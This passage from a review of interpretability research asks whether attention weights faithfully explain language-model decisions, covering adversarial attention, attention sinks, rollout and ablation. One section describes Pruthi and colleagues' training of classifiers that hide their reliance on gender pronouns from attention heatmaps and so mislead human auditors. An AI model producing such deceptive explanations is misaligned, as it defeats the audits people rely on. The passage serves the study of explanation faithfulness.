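Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items in sets, starting at the top of a ranking and continuing until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking and with one based on gradients, meaning how quickly the decision score changes as an item's attention weight changes.

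The attention ranking usually did better than the random ranking but worse than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In the models that applied attention directly to all the words in a document, the decision often changed only after most of the words were removed. In those cases, the words with the highest attention weights were not enough to account for the decision.

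The gradient has an advantage in this test because it reflects what each hidden state contributes to the output. The effect of removing an item from a weighted sum depends roughly on its weight multiplied by its contribution. Ranking by that product often required even fewer erasures than ranking by the gradient alone.

Serrano and Smith also tested models without an encoder and found that attention ranked words about as well as the gradient or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging encoder. Overall, Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

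### The case for the defence

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but gave two reasons for rejecting what Jain and Wallace had inferred from changing the weights.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the component that computes them was trained together with the others. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that link, which was the reason for treating attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had shown that other weights would give the same output, but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

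Their other reason is that an explanation need not be the only one. In their words, attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought Jain and Wallace's search was too easy. A classifier with two labels reduces the whole text to one number, and many sets of weights can produce the same number. Suppose three words have contributions (θ · hₜ) of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give a total of 1. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 also give 1, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although these last two sets put weight on different words. The search could adjust every word's weight separately for each review, and the average IMDb review in the data has 179 words.

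Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on classifiers with two labels. They scored most of the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the same classifier with all its attention weights fixed to be equal. On AG News, where the task is to separate world news from business news, F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the newsgroup posts, it was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones. Because learning the weights barely improved the scores, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that these tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, and dropped both datasets. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

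These figures help explain Jain and Wallace's results. Their lowest correlation, 0.08, came from the newsgroup posts, where the learned weights hardly mattered, and their clearest exception was the diabetes task, where using equal weights lowered performance the most.

**Random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights were similar across classifiers for short film-review sentences but varied widely for hospital summaries of patients without diabetes. Very different weights for these summaries are therefore less remarkable, since ordinary retraining also produces them.

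This comparison only partly favours attention, though. If two equally good classifiers have very different heatmaps for the same summary, a reader who sees only one heatmap may mistake a pattern that arose by chance in training for the reason for the prediction.

**Guiding a simpler model.** In their third test, they fixed one model's attention weights inside a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, the simpler model should do better with them. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score with four sets of weights. The adversarial weights come from the fourth test, in which a model learned to attend differently.

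| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own on every task. On both film-review tasks, it did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights, so the adversarial weights were emphasising unhelpful words. This didn't happen on the anaemia task, partly because the adversarial weights there were closer to the original ones.

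This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. But it shows that the highly weighted words are useful for predicting the label, not that the BiLSTM itself relied on them. The BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the whole review, so it could give high weights to the positive words in a review it is already going to classify as positive. The weights would then give the simpler model information about the BiLSTM's prediction as well as about which words are useful.

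**A trained adversary.** The last test answers their own objection to inserting weights by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same outputs as the original while attending as differently as possible. For each text, its training minimised this quantity:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The subscript b marks the original (base) model and a marks the adversary. KL is another measure of how different two sets of attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards that difference. The adversary has to compute its attention weights from each text in the ordinary way, so they can't be set freely for each text.

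On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary whose attention differed from the original's by a JSD of more than 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69, but whose F1 was level with the original's. How much more the attention could change without lowering F1 depended on the task. On IMDb, an adversary with a JSD of 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original model's 0.902. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a JSD of 0.646 had an F1 of only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original.

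Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they called the effect in Jain and Wallace's search "a considerable exaggeration". They also wrote that such adversaries should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. On IMDb, the concession is larger than their title suggests, because a properly trained model came close to the maximum difference with no drop in F1.

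### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also objected to weights inserted by hand, because nobody would rely on a heatmap the model never produces. They asked whether someone could train a classifier whose own heatmaps mislead.

They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

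penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the impermissible words. With λ set to 1, the penalty is about 4.6 when those words get 99 per cent of the attention, 0.69 when they get half, and 0.01 when they get 1 per cent. The penalty applies only to attention, so the model can still use the words in any other way.

Their clearest test used Wikipedia biographies that they had labelled male or female using only the pronouns in the text. A BiLSTM classified 63.3 per cent of the biographies correctly when the pronouns were removed and 100 per cent when they were included, with 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns. After training with the penalty on attention to the pronouns, it was still 100 per cent accurate, but less than a millionth of one per cent of its attention was on them. The classifier must still have been using the pronouns, because nothing else in the text could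 have given perfect accuracy.

Training a model to move its attention away from useful words sometimes lowered its accuracy. In another task, Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to each film review and trained classifiers to attend to it instead of the review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent. BERT, an early transformer, stayed above 90 per cent, even though every head in the part they manipulated put at most a tiny fraction of its attention on the review.

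The researchers found two ways in which the models still used the pronouns despite the penalty. In the BiLSTM, information about the pronouns had moved into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified more than 99 per cent of biographies correctly. A model without an encoder couldn't move information between words, and setting the weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 50 per cent. It had learned pronoun vectors of much greater magnitude, which still had an effect when multiplied by tiny weights.

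They then tested whether the manipulated heatmaps would fool people. Three graduate students examined predictions from classifiers that labelled people as surgeons or other physicians and relied partly on gender. The students said that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention heatmaps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated how well the manipulated heatmaps captured the reasons for the predictions at 2.67 out of 4, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

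Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the training results don't depend on the students. An auditor who doesn't know how a developer trained a classifier can't take a low attention weight as proof that the classifier ignores a word. Pruthi and colleagues deliberately rewarded models for producing deceptive heatmaps, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces them.

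### Using input attribution instead

By 2020, Bastings and Filippova thought that the debate was missing the simpler question of why to use attention at all. Most of these papers were about which input words mattered most to an output, and were usually meant for model developers. Bastings and Filippova wrote that for this purpose it is "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention", because input attribution methods already exist to do this.

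Besides occlusion, they describe methods based on gradients, and they distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, which is how much the input contributed to this output. If a model computes 3a + b, where a is 0 and b is 2, the output is three times as sensitive to a as to b, but a contributes nothing and b contributes 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. A related method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over a series of inputs from a blank text to the real one, which helps when the gradient at the real text is close to zero.

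These methods can follow the whole path from the input words to the output, and they take little compute. A gradient requires one line of code and one extra backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova found it odd that researchers judged attention by how well it matched gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

Bibal and colleagues reply that a model learns its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could also serve as an explanation without an additional tool. But this isn't evidence that the weights are faithful. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention can be useful for other purposes. They cite a study in which heatmaps from a model trained to match human attention helped people finish a task faster. They also admit that some attribution methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores for separate words explains an output "only in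 a very narrow sense".

### Do attribution methods agree with one another?

Attribution methods should at least agree with one another if they are to replace attention or serve as the standard for judging it. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five newer methods on two film-review datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. They tested a BiLSTM and a small transformer, DistilBERT, for which they combined the attention weights from all layers into one score per word.

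Some of the five methods are closely related, so agreement between them means little. The table therefore leaves out the two most closely related pairs and shows the range of mean tau among the rest in each setting.

| Model and task | Attention with attribution methods | Attribution methods with one another |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb reviews | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| BiLSTM, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.22 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
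| DistilBERT, all five datasets | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.003 to 0.29 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, which is close to what Jain and Wallace studied, attention agreed with the attribution methods less than they agreed with one another. On the SNLI sentence pairs, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. With DistilBERT, none of the less closely related methods agreed well. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a mean tau of only 0.04 to 0.18. A low correlation with any one of these methods therefore can't show that attention over a transformer is wrong, because the other methods would fail the same test.

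Neely and colleagues also objected that rank correlation can be low even when heatmaps look alike. For one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01 because the methods ordered the remaining words differently. Their other objection was that the test assumes there is one ideal ranking. When two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which should rank higher.

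Mohankumar and colleagues also thought that the least important words distort tau, so they used Pearson correlation, which gives more influence to large differences in the scores. For ordinary LSTMs, they found mean correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on the newsgroup posts, where Jain and Wallace's tau had been 0.37 and about 0.1, respectively. The models weren't identical, but the gap suggests that attention and gradients often agree about the few most important words and disagree about the rest. However, Mohankumar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 on pairs of questions, and Neely and colleagues report that Pearson correlation gave them results similar to tau, so the choice of statistic explains at most part of the disagreement.

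Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation and that people check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. The first recommendation follows from their results, but the second would test only whether an explanation is plausible. A classifier that relies on pronouns could pass that test with one of Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated heatmaps.

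In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested attention without comparing it with another attribution method. They sorted each text's hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much the states at each rank revealed about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the type of attention used in most of the 2019 experiments, states with higher weights tended to reveal more. When the weights were nearly equal, their order did not reliably indicate which states revealed more.

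This supports Serrano and Smith's view that attention is a noisy guide to importance. But it concerns hidden states, and a hidden state can be informative because of the information it holds from other words. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues point out that a state with a very small weight gets little correction during training, so the low weight may be why the state is uninformative.

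### Facts and definitions

Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with Jain and Wallace on more facts than the titles of their papers suggest. They accepted that attention over a BiLSTM correlates poorly with gradient and leave-one-out measures of importance, and the adversarial models they trained confirmed that models with very different attention can give nearly the same outputs. The two pairs disagreed about how different the attention can be when a model has to compute it itself, and the answer varied by task.

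A 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, as described by Bibal and colleagues, found that changing the learned attention weights seriously harms performance on tasks with two input texts, such as translation or sentence comparison, but not when a model classifies a single text. A stance classifier receives a text and a target, so it may be closer to the two-text tasks. But a model can need its attention weights even if they don't accurately rank words by importance. Jain and Wallace found only modest correlations between attention and gradients on sentence pairs too, with a mean tau of 0.36 to 0.42.

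The dispute over whether an explanation must be unique was mainly about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, which need not be faithful. Under that definition, a decision can have several acceptable explanations, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights don't undermine attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternatives are a problem if an explanation must show what was responsible for the output.

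Suppose a recurrent classifier labels the tram sentence "against" with most of its attention on "late", and would give the same label with most of its attention on "again". Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the classifier put its weight on "late", and Jain and Wallace are right that this doesn't show that it chose "against" because of that weight. These claims are compatible because where the classifier put its attention is a separate question from whether that attention affected the label.

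Grimsley and colleagues (2020), whose argument Bibal and colleagues summarise, go further and argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model. This seems too strong for a classifier with one attention layer, because Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping every hidden state fixed, and measured the effect. However, the model would never compute those weights itself, so it is unclear how much the result reveals about the model in normal use. Experiments that block attention in large language models face the same difficulty.

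## Why can a heavily attended word have little effect on the output?

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer, but a transformer has hundreds of heads, and the results of most of them go through many more computations before the output. Several things can keep a high weight from having much effect, and the first happens inside the head.

### The weight multiplies something

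A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing. Suppose that one head in a stance classifier reads the tram sentence, and that we know how much each word would change the score for "against" if the head put all its weight there (these figures are invented):

| Word | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution to the score |
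|---|---|---|---|
| "line" | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| "wonderful" | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

"Wonderful" changes the score five times as much as "line" does, and in the opposite direction, even though "line" would look six times as important on a heatmap of the attention weights.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that includes the missing factor. They wrote a head's output at position i as:

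yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

A heatmap shows the attention weight αᵢⱼ. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length, or norm, of the weighted vector. Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and f(xⱼ) is what the head would copy from that position after applying the value and output matrices.

BERT's input includes a separator marker. Earlier researchers had found that this marker draws a lot of attention, but changing how much it receives barely affects BERT's predictions. Vector norms measured on 992 Wikipedia passages explain why. The more weight a head put on the separator, the shorter the vector it copied from the separator tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so raw weights mislead most about markers and, to a lesser extent, punctuation.

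BERT also copied shorter vectors from common words. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector but at only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an attention heatmap doesn't show that the model discounts words like "the".

A norm has no sign, though. It would show that "wonderful" contributes more than "line" in the table above, but not that it lowers the score, and it can't show when two contributions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore added direction:

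contribution = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

In this formula, v is the vector the head would copy from a token and o is the output of the whole attention layer. The cosine is 1 if v and o point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions sum to 1 across all tokens and heads, but some can be negative.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone then calculated how much of the variation in these contributions each factor could explain in Llama 3.1 8B:

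| Factors used | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Weight × length | 16% | 58% |
| Weight × direction | 61% | 83% |

For ordinary tokens, attention is a fair guide but explains less than half of the variation, and direction adds more than length does.

They also tested the measure by removing tokens' value vectors in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At every removal rate, contribution weights were better than raw attention at identifying the tokens that mattered for the models' predictions. The test excluded attention sinks, whose removal does disproportionate damage. The formula measures only what a token adds to one layer's output, and some of that output may not affect the choice between "for" and "against".

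### Attention sinks

The gap between weight and effect is widest at the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that put an average weight of more than 0.3 on it. In LLaMA3-8B this was 99 per cent of heads, and it was still 91 per cent when the input was a random string of tokens, so the cause can't be the meaning of the text. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 per cent of all attention goes to the start marker, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

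*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little to the output. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it high attention scores. But its value vector is much shorter than average, so it contributes little despite those scores.

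The usual explanation is that softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The apostrophe's value vector was the longest and the marker's was the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing when there is no apostrophe.

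*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a model must act when it meets a trigger and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can reduce its error to near zero only by putting nearly all its attention on a fixed token, called a sink, at every position without a trigger. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the same task without a sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that when one token has nearly all the weight, the head's output nearly equals that token's value vector, so that vector must be small for the head to do nothing.

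Barbero and colleagues think sinks also stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information between positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too alike to be useful. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. If this is the reason for sinks, larger models should have stronger ones. Barbero and colleagues found this within the Llama 3.1 family, but Gu and colleagues saw this trend in only one of the five families they compared.

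Researchers disagree about whether a sink does anything. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes two rival views, that the sink is an empty place for unused attention or that the model stores information there for later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument for something close to the second view, that the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

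Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a third role for the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, its value vector points slightly against the other tokens' value vectors (cosine about −0.2), which point slightly in the same direction as one another (about +0.2). Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions. The researchers suggest that the first token cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant words. A heavily attended first token may still have little to do with the prompt's topic.

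The same heatmap can mean different things in different models, because a sink in an image may add little to the output in one model and much more in another. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that accept images and text. In models with full attention in every layer, the image sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the heads' output. Removing them left Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy unchanged at 73 per cent. In Gemma 4, some layers can't attend to the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changed the direction of the output considerably. Zhang's removal of sinks from the search maps described earlier may therefore have been harmless for the Qwen model but hidden real contributions in the Gemma one.

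### Models without sinks

Model designers can remove sinks by giving heads another way to contribute nothing. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with separate weights that need not sum to 1, and sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax but added a gate, which multiplies each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the models performed slightly better. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) says it remains unclear how the gate suppresses sinks.

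Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) also found, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, that changes to a model's design can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This doesn't contradict the damage that Cunningham and Muça Cirone saw, because they altered a sink that a trained model already depended on.

Heatmaps from gated models should be easier to read, but they don't show the gate, which is another multiplier. A head could put 0.6 of its weight on "late" and still be nearly inactive because its gate is at 0.01. In a model with sinks, the weight on the first token would have shown that the head was nearly inactive. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights can mislead because it removes this evidence. If the sink has 0.97 of the weight and "late" has 0.02, the rescaled weight on "late" is 0.67, although the head may be copying almost nothing.

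### A position is not its word

Even when a head copies a lot from a position, it may not be copying information about the word there. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. At 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, another word contributed more than the word at that position.

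Even from the last layer's vectors, Brunner and colleagues could identify 93 per cent of the original words with a simple learned transformation. The word that labels a position in a heatmap is therefore usually still represented in that position's vector, but the attention head may be using other information stored there.

Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, found a clear case of heavily attended words having little effect on the output. They gave the model number sequences in which the differences repeat but the numbers don't. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 and later ends with 444, 450. In the earlier part, a difference of +6 is followed by −8. The last difference is also +6, so the next number should be 450 − 8 = 442.

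To answer, the model needs the difference of −8, which Chowdhury and colleagues could decode from the model's vector at the position of "409". They then copied internal states from such sequences into a sequence of only 100s. Copying the state from that one position made the model more likely to answer 100 plus the stored difference. Someone who saw "409" in dark red would naturally assume that the model was using the number 409, when it was using the difference, −8.

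### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and adjusts the resulting table of weights, W, to account for the vector that each position already has:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

I is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own information. Rollout assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector. It then multiplies all the layers' adjusted tables together.

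Suppose a two-layer model reads the tram sentence followed by a question about the tram line. In the first layer, "line" in the question puts 0.6 of its weight on "late" and the rest on itself. In the second layer, the last position puts 0.8 on "line" and the rest on itself. Halving these weights gives 0.3 and 0.4, so rollout gives "late" a score of 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, at the last position. A heatmap of the second layer alone would give it zero.

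Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from each word. They compared both methods with raw attention in the last layer. The first two rows of the table are for a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, and the third is for DistilBERT classifying the sentiment of short texts.

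| Task and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blanking out words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

These are average rank correlations. Rollout was a large improvement when the researchers blanked out words in the verb task, but none of the methods closely matched gradients on sentiment, which is more like stance detection. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention, not with any attribution method designed to measure relevance.

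Rollout accounts for mixing, but it models every head as copying a position's information unchanged, so a short value vector counts as much as a long one. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, and because its scores are never negative, it can't represent cancellation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's vectors change.

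Attention sinks make rollout less reliable for models that generate text. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on models in which every position can attend to every other, and warned that masking later tokens would bias it towards early ones. If every position put 0.8 of its attention on the start marker, rollout would move 0.4 of the prompt words' remaining weight to the marker in each layer. After ten layers, the words would have only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, of the total weight.

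### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace found, by searching, alternative attention weights that left a classifier's output almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a transformer's input text is long enough, there are always different attention weights that give exactly the same output for a head.

A head's output at one position is a weighted sum with one vector per token. In BERT, each value vector has 64 entries, so at most 64 of the vectors in the sum can be independent of one another. If a text has more tokens than that, there must be a set of changes to the weights, ã, that cancels out:

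Σⱼ ãⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0

Adding ã to the weights has no effect on the head's output. The new weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more condition, so the proof applies only to inputs of at least 66 tokens. The weights can't be negative either, but a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output.

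The proof wouldn't apply to a prompt with the tram sentence and a short question, which would have well under 66 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B splits vectors of 4,096 entries among 32 heads, giving each head 128, so its threshold is 130 tokens. A short social media post may have fewer tokens than that, but a news article will have more.

The proof guarantees that some alternative weights give the same output, but not that they look very different from the original ones. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, there may be little room to change the weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that an alternative should count only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights inserted by hand. Researchers also don't need to infer the weights from the output, because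 they can record them as the model computes them. The proof does rule out the claim that a head's output on a long text required exactly the weights on the heatmap.

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this largely removed the peak of attention on the separator token. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that this makes it hard to interpret.

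### Attending to a word in order to suppress it

A head can also attend strongly to a word and make the model less likely to output it. The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across sentences of this kind, the model preferred the right name to the other one in 99.3 per cent of cases.

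Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of the main ones, which they called name movers, attend to a name and raise its score. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Two others, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their scores. A heatmap of either kind could show "Mary" in dark red, and an average over both would combine their attention weights even though their effects on the output partly cancel.

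A third group of heads attends to the second "John" and changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". A heatmap of the third group's attention would highlight "John", even though this group helps the model answer "Mary".

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied how one of the two negative heads behaves on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

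Copy suppression seems to be the head's main function. McDougall and colleagues fed the head each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and in 85 per cent of cases that token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head did except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the score for "Mary" falls less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the model's compensation in this task to the two negative heads.

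### When attention does track effect

The name movers are also the best evidence in favour of attention weights. Over 500 examples, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between a name mover's attention to a name and how strongly the head's output raised that name's score. For these heads, more attention to a name usually does mean a larger effect.

They could say this because they also knew what the heads write. They first found the heads by measuring each one's direct effect on the answer, then looked at where the heads attended. They also ran the vectors for individual names through each of these heads. The same name came out among the top five predictions in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Without these checks, nobody could tell from a heatmap whether a head was a name mover or a negative name mover.

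A similar approach might work for stance. If researchers had shown that a head raises the score for "against" whenever it attends to a complaint, the head's weight on "late" would be good evidence of how much "late" contributed through that head. But that evidence would cover only one head, and copying a name is much simpler than judging a stance.

### Routes outside attention

An attention map leaves out everything that happens within a position. Each layer adds its output to the position's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. A word's information can stay in the stream at its own position through every layer without any head using it. Between the attention layers, feed-forward layers transform each position's vector separately and can amplify, change or cancel what a head has added.

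The name task also depends on the feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could usually still complete the sentences when they disabled any one feed-forward layer after the first, but it failed when they disabled all of those layers at once. Their circuit of 26 heads therefore describes how information moves between the names, but not everything the model needs to produce the answer.

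Feed-forward layers help create attention sinks, the most prominent feature of many heatmaps, even though the heatmaps don't show those layers. Sun and colleagues traced this process in several Llama and Qwen models. Early feed-forward layers add enormous values to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors, and these values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel them. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. A vector with a few enormous entries is then almost the same whatever the text, so it can give the token a stable key that draws attention everywhere.

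Heatmaps also don't show how much each head adds to the residual stream. Every head's weights sum to 1, so a head that adds very little looks as important as one that adds a lot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes 2019 experiments in which researchers could remove some heads with prominent attention with almost no loss in performance, while some heads that looked minor proved critical.

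Gradients can measure a token's influence through all these routes at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a small change in a token's input vector would change the model's output, whether the change travels through attention, feed-forward layers or the residual stream. When LLaMA-3.2 1B predicted that a person was "liberal", the method attributed this prediction mainly to the earlier word "Columbia". In tests that removed tokens from the input, two versions of the method beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. The method gives only one score per token, so it can show that "late" influenced the answer but not which heads or layers carried that influence.

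## Does the output change when attention is changed?

The 2019 experiments shuffled or erased attention weights in small classifiers. Most of these classifiers had one attention layer, so the new weights fed almost directly into the output. In a large language model, changing one head changes the input to every later layer. The conclusions researchers can draw therefore depend on what they changed and what they held fixed.

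### How researchers intervene

Attention knockout blocks chosen links between positions. Researchers set the attention scores for those links to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weights become zero. The mask for later tokens works the same way. Researchers can block links to a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. In the tram prompt, they might stop the last position from attending to "late" in ten of the model's layers, then compare the probability of "against" with its value in an ordinary run.

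Blocking a head's attention to one word increases its other weights, because they still have to sum to 1. Suppose a head has a weight of 0.5 on "late", 0.3 on "wonderful" and 0.2 on everything else. Blocking "late" doubles the weight on "wonderful" to 0.6. If the model then becomes less likely to output "against", the reason could be that the head no longer gets information from "late", or that it now copies twice as much from "wonderful".

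This problem is worst when researchers block an attention sink. If the nearly idle head described earlier could no longer attend to the start marker, it would start copying "late", a word it had given almost no weight. Setting the marker's weight to zero without rescaling the others would instead shrink the sum, which Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid.

A gentler method adds a number b, called a bias, to the scores of chosen tokens before the softmax. If those tokens had a total share p of a head's attention, their new share is:

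p′ = eᵇp / (1 − p + eᵇp)

A bias of 2 raises the chosen tokens' total share of attention from 0.10 to 0.45. The remaining tokens' share falls by the same amount, and the proportions within each group stay the same.

Researchers can also replace a head's entire output. Kadem and Zheng describe two common versions: zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. A large effect shows that the head mattered, but not that its attention weights did, because the replacement also removes what the head copied. A narrower method replaces only the head's query with an average one. This changes the attention weights but not how the head copies information from the tokens it attends to.

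The table shows what each method does to a head when researchers alter only that head's layer.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Chosen weights become zero and the others grow | Queries, keys and values |
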